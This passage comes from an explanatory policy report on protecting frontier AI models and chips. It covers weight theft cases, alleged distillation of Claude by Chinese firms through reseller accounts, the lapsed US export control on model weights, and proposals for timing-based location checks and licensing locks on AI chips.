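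LLaMA was weaker than the best commercial models of the time, and nobody has linked the leak to a major crime. In July 2023 Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use. Meta had long favoured open research, so the leak may not have been the reason for this open release.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. He copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The documents described the hardware and software Google uses to train large models, but the case did not involve model weights.

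While at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. Less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023, he downloaded the documents to his own computer. Officers arrested him in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began.

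A San Francisco jury convicted the former Google engineer in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer as telling the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them".

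In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). His ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*) but upheld the trade-secret convictions.

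Each of those carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day, with a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Shanghai Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its funds. Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in them.

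A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped Ding, because 2,000 pages come to only 200 megabytes even at 100 kilobytes a page, and a 10-megabit connection carries that in under three minutes. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that, unlike weights, which are one large file, know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of it away. The report identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain such knowledge.

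### How well developers guard their weights

RAND had already published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker each should withstand. The study lists 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
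|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Ding was an insider, so a company at level 3 should be able to stop someone like him from taking its weights.

The speaker in *Security* noted that developers have not made public the security levels they have reached, so outsiders must infer them from company policies. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for its strongest model. The standard covered attacks by criminal groups and most insiders, but not by sophisticated insiders or state agencies that specifically target the company, which makes it roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended levels 2 to 4, depending on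 how dangerous a model's abilities were, but a company may not have met the levels it recommends.

Commercial data centres still seem some way off Security Level 5, the level needed to keep out the best state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only a first draft of the requirements, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level.

Anthropic had two security failures in the spring of 2026, neither of which is known to have exposed any weights. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that a packaging error in March published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In April, members of a private chat group reportedly got access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public, on the day the company announced it. Fortune (2026), citing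 Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed the model's online location from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

Anthropic told Euronews (2026) that it was investigating and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The group could use Mythos only while Anthropic's computers ran the model for it. With the weights, the group could have run the model elsewhere, and nobody could have cut off its access.

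### Distillation through false accounts

A company can imitate a model without breaking into anything, by sending it a great many prompts, storing the answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies accuse Chinese competitors of doing it to their models without permission.

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

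In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude, in a letter that Reuters saw. By September it had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese developers, including the phone maker Xiaomi. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives Alibaba's total, which was nine times the other three combined.

| Accused company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | What the prompts were after |
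|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers that control large numbers of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with requests from other customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. The resellers played much the same role as the front companies in the chip cases.

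On average, each of the 24,000 accounts had about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could have in a few weeks, so no single account had to look suspicious. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by linking accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. It also matched some of the data attached to requests with individual DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

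*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, Anthropic's strongest.

The US government has backed the companies. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that these six companies had allegedly extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from Claude and versions of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

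### What the accused say

The companies have said little. CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three that Anthropic named in February, and Alibaba had not responded by the time the Chinese state newspaper Global Times went to press in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called a similar White House accusation "pure slander".

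Tian is right that the technique is normal, and Anthropic agrees, but the dispute is over permission. Anthropic's terms of service forbid this use, though breaking a website's terms is much less serious than stealing a file. Fortune (2026) described how hard it is to distinguish theft from standard practice. Anthropic is also in an awkward position to complain about others using its work, since in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

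Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported chip controls, so it benefits if people believe the accusations. Outsiders cannot check the account data behind them. But OpenAI and three federal agencies have made similar accusations, and the details about MiniMax's change of target are specific enough to embarrass Anthropic if they were wrong. Large-scale distillation probably took place, though the exact totals come only from Anthropic.

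### How much a model learns by imitation

Early experiments suggested that distillation was cheap but copied a model's style more than its abilities. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600, and the resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions far better than LLaMA. Two months later Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested similar imitations of ChatGPT. Human raters liked the answers, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and gained little in factual accuracy, coding or problem-solving.

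Later results were better where the answers included detailed reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that a much smaller model trained on worked solutions from its own R1 model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. The same small model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's help. Worked solutions are therefore the valuable part of a model's answers, which fits Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all tried to make Claude write out its reasoning.

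A distiller still needs a good model to start from. If each of the 16 million exchanges had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek first trained V3. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would be about 1%. The answers can improve particular skills late in training, but they cannot replace the costly first stage, in which a model gets most of its general knowledge.

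It is unknown how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. The federal advisory called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In a White House memo, Michael Kratsios wrote more cautiously that distilled products "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, as ASIS International reports. A model can do well on those benchmarks and badly on other tasks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures the effect on Chinese AI as a whole.

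Just Security says Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain why the gap is so small. If so, the quality of Chinese models is weaker evidence against chip controls than it seems. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for those controls, because distillers need advanced chips to train on the outputs they collect. That is true of the largest models, but training Alpaca took only eight chips for a few hours, so chip controls will do little to stop small companies from copying narrow skills.

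Developers can respond by verifying customers, hiding their models' full reasoning and sharing signs of distillation with one another. Anthropic is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. None of this is likely to end the practice, because a company that sells answers to millions of people cannot easily refuse customers acting for a competitor. House investigators found that after American companies tightened access in response to DeepSeek, Chinese users still got in through resellers and foreign intermediaries.

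### The US control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave model weights their own entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). At full rated speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 117 days to perform that many operations, and they would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

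The rule also covered some weights that developers produced abroad using American technology. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud companies to watch for foreign-owned customers that trained such a model on rented American computers, because those customers could then send the weights to their parent companies' countries.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Two days before that deadline, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, so the licensing of weights never began in practice. The rule remained in the regulations, and companies had to judge how risky it was to ignore it, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. BIS sent a replacement for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In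 November 2026 BIS deleted ECCN 4E091, along with most of the Diffusion Rule, Morrison Foerster reports.

Supporters of a control on weights could argue that chip controls make little sense without one. A company barred from having the chips gets most of the benefit if someone else trains the model and sends it the weights. Laws against theft do not apply when a lawful owner sells weights to a foreign army, but a licensing requirement would have. BIS could also have made good security a condition of storing weights abroad.

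The main argument against the control was that thieves do not apply for licences. The rule would have mostly burdened developers who already had strong commercial reasons to keep their weights secret. The Trump administration called the whole Diffusion Rule "burdensome", according to Kharon, and industry and allied governments had protested against it.

The threshold was also a poor measure of danger. The chip-hours DeepSeek reported imply that training V3 took at most 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit. A company that improves its model by distillation may need even less computing power to reach the same abilities. But a developer could work out in advance from a count of operations whether it would need a licence, which it could not do from a test of abilities.

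The control did not cover openly released weights because export rules generally do not apply to information that anyone can already get. Once a developer has posted a file publicly, requiring a licence to send it to a particular country serves no purpose. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the better model. Requiring permission before posting weights would have been a more severe measure, and it would have met the same free-speech objections as the limits on encryption code.

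If BIS had refused to let a developer send its weights to a data centre in one country, the exemption would still have let the developer publish them for everyone, including buyers in China. Most developers of closed models would never do this, because they would be giving away their main product. But Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and no American licence applies to those.

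## Locks and location checks built into chips

Customs officers and auditors usually lose sight of a chip once it reaches a dishonest buyer, but a lock built into the chip stays with it. Some legislators and researchers therefore want AI chips that can prove where they are, or that stop working without permission. But the owner has the chip, can study it for years and may want the lock to fail, a problem that makers of consumer electronics have already faced.

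### DVD copy protection

Film studios wanted protection against copying before they would release films on DVD. Electronics companies scrambled the discs and gave the keys only to manufacturers that accepted their rules. The first players went on sale in Japan in November 1996. Just under three years later, in October 1999, Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, released a program that unscrambled the discs, which he had developed with two people he knew only online.

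Johansen, who was not trying to make money, said he wanted to watch his own DVDs on a computer running Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. The lock's design helped him because every player had to contain a key, and one company had hidden its key badly. The keys were also only 40 bits long, the length that US rules had made easy to export.

Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003. In the United States, film studios won a court order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting the program, but other people kept sharing it. The lock still had some effect, because makers of DVD players needed a licence and could not lawfully sell Americans a machine that copied protected discs. DVD sales kept growing until the mid-2000s.

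### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021 Nvidia's gaming cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid users for doing huge numbers of calculations. To get more cards to gamers, Nvidia designed the RTX 3060, released on 25 February, to roughly halve its mining speed when it detected Ethereum mining. Nvidia said nobody could simply remove the limit because the chip, its driver software and its firmware (the low-level software stored on a device) checked one another.

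In mid-March, less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia accidentally published a test version of its driver without the limit. It began selling cards with a revised limiter in May. By August, independent programmers had restored about 70% of full mining speed on those cards. NiceHash, which runs a marketplace for mining, restored all of it in May 2022, a year after the revised cards went on sale.

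These programmers had a commercial motive, because makers of mining software usually take a small share of what their users earn. A miner with 1,000 limited cards could gain as much output by downloading the new software as by buying 1,000 more.

Ethereum stopped paying miners in September 2022, only four months after the limiter failed completely. A lock does not have to last forever if what it protects loses value. AI chips also lose value as better ones appear, so a lock that held for three years could be useful.

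The limiter had to recognise mining from a card's calculations, much as New York's printer law needs software that can recognise gun parts. A location check is simpler because it does not depend on what the chip is doing.

### How a chip can show roughly where it is

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate AI chips. Its signals often do not reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends timing the chip's replies instead:

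1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it. The signature is a code that only a holder of the key can produce.
3. The chip sends the signed reply, and the landmark stops the timer.
4. The landmark checks the signature against a list of chips and calculates the farthest the chip could be.

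The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres is at most

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100t.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The real distance is nearly always shorter, because cables do not run straight and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

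IAPS illustrates this with real connection times to a landmark in Osaka, Japan.

| Where the chip is | One-way time to Osaka | Farthest it could be | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | about 400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | about 1,350 km |

The Tokyo reply rules out China, whose nearest territory is about 1,000 kilometres from Osaka. The Shanghai reply leaves China possible, which gives officials a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the chip is there, because a circle of 4,848 kilometres also includes all of Japan and much of Southeast Asia.

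The method suits the places where smugglers have been most active. Hainan, the nearest part of China likely to have a large data centre, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to respond to a landmark in Singapore, while a chip in Johor, just across the strait, could respond in a few. The method works badly near a border. The Polish city of Gdansk, for example, is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, and a signal can make the round trip in one millisecond.

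The checks would be cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and a network of landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The top of that range is about what smugglers charge for 31 servers. A small team has already built a working version for the H100 in a few weeks, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports tracking.

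### Why the check depends on a secret key

An owner who delays a chip's replies can only make it look farther away, because a longer reply time widens the circle within which the chip could be. To make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it were in Johor, the owner would need a reply to arrive sooner than light in fibre allows.

This protection is strongest if the landmark clears only chips that reply within a fixed time. Some systems instead estimate a position from typical internet speeds. An owner could distort this estimate by using an unusually fast private line or by delaying some replies more than others. Radio and laser links can also be faster than fibre. IAPS considered basing the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. A 10-millisecond round trip would then show that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, instead of 1,000.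 But chips at their declared locations would often fail this stricter test, perhaps more than half the time.

A timing check measures the distance to whatever device holds the chip's key. If someone copied the key out of a chip in Shenzhen, an ordinary computer in Johor could answer in the chip's place, and the landmark would not detect the substitution. Each chip has its own key, so one stolen key would compromise only one chip, whereas a single DVD player's key helped unlock many discs. But a technique for extracting the key from one chip would probably work on others of the same design.

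James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told AI Frontiers (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that Nvidia's key sits on the chip itself and is very small and hard to remove. In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment could extract secret keys from the security features of some Intel and AMD processors. Some chips, apparently including the H100, have protection against reinstalling older firmware, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this protection probably not secure enough and says new chips could be needed.

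Many smugglers would not need to defeat the location check. A buyer in China who never expects to deal with Nvidia again can disconnect the chip from the internet. A broker in Malaysia has more reason to fake the chip's replies, because the broker wants to place another order and needs the chips from the last one to appear to still be in Malaysia.

### What a silent chip proves

A chip that does not respond to a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, in a box, or in a lawful data centre that keeps its computers off the internet for security. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage.

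A chip's failure to answer a location check is stronger evidence of smuggling when smuggling is more common. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 chips have been smuggled and none of those 100 answers. If 5% of the other 9,900 fail to answer for innocent reasons, that adds 495 silent chips. At these invented rates, only 100 of the 595 silent chips, about 17%, are smuggled, so officials should not treat one chip's silence as proof of smuggling.

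If a whole order of chips doesn't respond to location checks for months, that is much stronger evidence of diversion. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly had the right stickers, but they could not have sent a cryptographically signed reply. If exporters had to require customers to connect their chips within, say, 90 days of delivery, failure to respond after that date would at least be a breach of contract, and officials could stop the next sale without first proving where the chips were.

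Location checks would mainly help by cutting schemes short. The Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case bought about $2.5 billion of servers over two years. If missing responses from the chips had led someone to stop sales after six months, and the orders had been evenly spread, three-quarters of the servers would never have shipped. This assumes that officials act quickly on a warning, but the Commerce Department took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed.

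A location check also cannot identify who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with Chinese ties. ByteDance's rented chips in Malaysia would pass a location check.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version six days later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The original bill gave the industry 180 days to comply, and the committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

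That version requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds, including periodic audits at the buyer's premises, so timed replies are not mandatory. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a buyer who knows the date can prepare. The department could still make audits unannounced, but the text does not require this.

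Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who assessed five kinds of check with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Only physical inspections and timed replies passed the team's tests for security and accuracy. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and Feldgoise says that timed replies still have serious limits and that inspections should supplement them.

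Avellar and Grunewald also favour a method that the Georgetown team rejected as insecure. Officials would pick chips at random and give the owner a day or two to send them to the nearest American embassy. The two teams probably disagree about how easily an owner could send a convincing fake, since Avellar and Grunewald warn of swapped serial numbers. If embassy staff could test the chips properly, a small random sample would usually expose a buyer who had lost a tenth of its stock, as in the warehouse audits.

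The chip industry opposes the Act. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026 the association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Act, replies that the industry wants proof that tracking works worldwide before anyone may require it on that scale. The industry is right that a prototype on a few H100s does not show how often a system would wrongly flag honest customers among millions of chips. A phased start in a few high-risk countries would help to measure that error rate.

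Nvidia may be less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) recounts his claim. Foster says that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. The account comes from one supporter of the bill, but Nvidia had already publicly acknowledged that developing a system for reporting location was technically feasible.

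The Chip Security Act's prospects improved in early December 2026. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the Act is one of three bills in the group, that congressional leaders had already agreed to include them, and that Scott's was the last approval needed. The Act would let the Commerce Department require either location tracking or monitoring of inventories. Congress has not yet passed the package.

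### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed at the time that the tool could show which country a chip was in, and that its use was optional. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether the tool could prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly and called known diversion "a drop in the bucket" next to China's domestic computing power.

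On 30 November 2026, shortly after Jensen Huang's return, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that, like Megaspeed, mainly rent out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and communication delays, so it seems to work partly by the method that IAPS recommended.

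The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. Nvidia's announcement names only neocloud providers, so the requirement may not apply to a trading company that says it is buying servers for its own use. Most of the front companies in the smuggling cases did not claim to be cloud providers.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in finding little diversion, because it may have to stop supplying any customer that looks suspicious. It would be safer for BIS or an independent auditor to receive the raw results than to rely on Nvidia's summary. Even so, a compulsory tool should make it harder for another cloud company to lose track of 50,000 chips without anyone noticing.

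### China's complaints and the fear of lost sales

In late July 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to discuss American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in its H20 chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips contained no "kill switches" or backdoors, and argued against adding them. The Chinese authorities have not published evidence that the H20 contained either.

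*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, points out that timed replies need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and that the Act requires neither. Critics have compared the Act to the Clipper chip, but Clipper gave the government keys to people's conversations, whereas a timed reply discloses only that a particular chip is within a certain distance. A foreign government might still worry that an American company could later change the firmware to do more, and a description of how the system works now cannot rule that out.

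Nvidia fears that customers who distrust tracked chips will buy from a competitor such as Huawei. That risk seems limited for now, since Huawei struggles to supply even China. If Chinese production expanded, the risk would grow, particularly in countries that want good relations with both the United States and China. Tracking could also help sales if BIS granted licences faster for tracked chips. BIS now requires licences for most sales to Malaysia and Singapore, so a buyer there may prefer a tracked chip to a long wait.

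### Chips that need permission to run

A location check can reveal that a chip has been smuggled, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Some proposals would make the chip itself enforce the rule. In 2025 Foster planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect to others.

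With one kind of lock, the manufacturer or a regulator would send each chip a signed licence that lasted, say, 90 days. The chip would check the signature and stop or slow down if no new licence arrived. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another kind, in which the chip works out its location and restricts itself in a forbidden area. IAPS suggests that the penalty could be slower links between chips, which would make a smuggled cluster unsuitable for training large models but leave a wrongly flagged customer with usable chips.

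An expiring licence makes a smuggled chip much less useful if the chip doesn't report in to renew it. If a chip has a useful life of four years, a buyer who could use it for only the first 90 days would get about 6% of its use. At one and a half times the list price, that buyer would pay about 24 times as much per day of use as a lawful owner. Few people would buy smuggled chips on those terms if the lock worked.

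Smugglers would gain a lot by breaking a lock on AI chips. Ethereum miners broke Nvidia's limiter to double the output of gaming cards. A cluster of 10,000 smuggled AI chips can cost $500 million, and unlocking them at $5,000 each would add $50 million, or 10%. A firmware flaw would be worse, because one program might unlock every chip of the same model. The lock would work better against brokers who sell a few servers at a time than against a government with its own laboratories.

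Licences would also create risks for honest owners. A fault at the licensing service, or an attacker who took control of it, could shut down data centres in many countries at once. Letting chips run for a few weeks after a missed renewal would protect owners from short failures, but it would also give smugglers those extra weeks. Governments that buy American chips would have to accept that Washington could switch the chips off. That is a much more serious demand than a location check, and it would strengthen Beijing's complaint.

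The proposals also differ in how soon they could start. Avellar and Grunewald expect that timed replies could be ready in about a year, using security features that advanced chips already have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years. A lock meant to withstand a determined owner probably needs new hardware, and major changes to a chip's design typically take two or three years. Chips that smugglers have already delivered would not have the new hardware.
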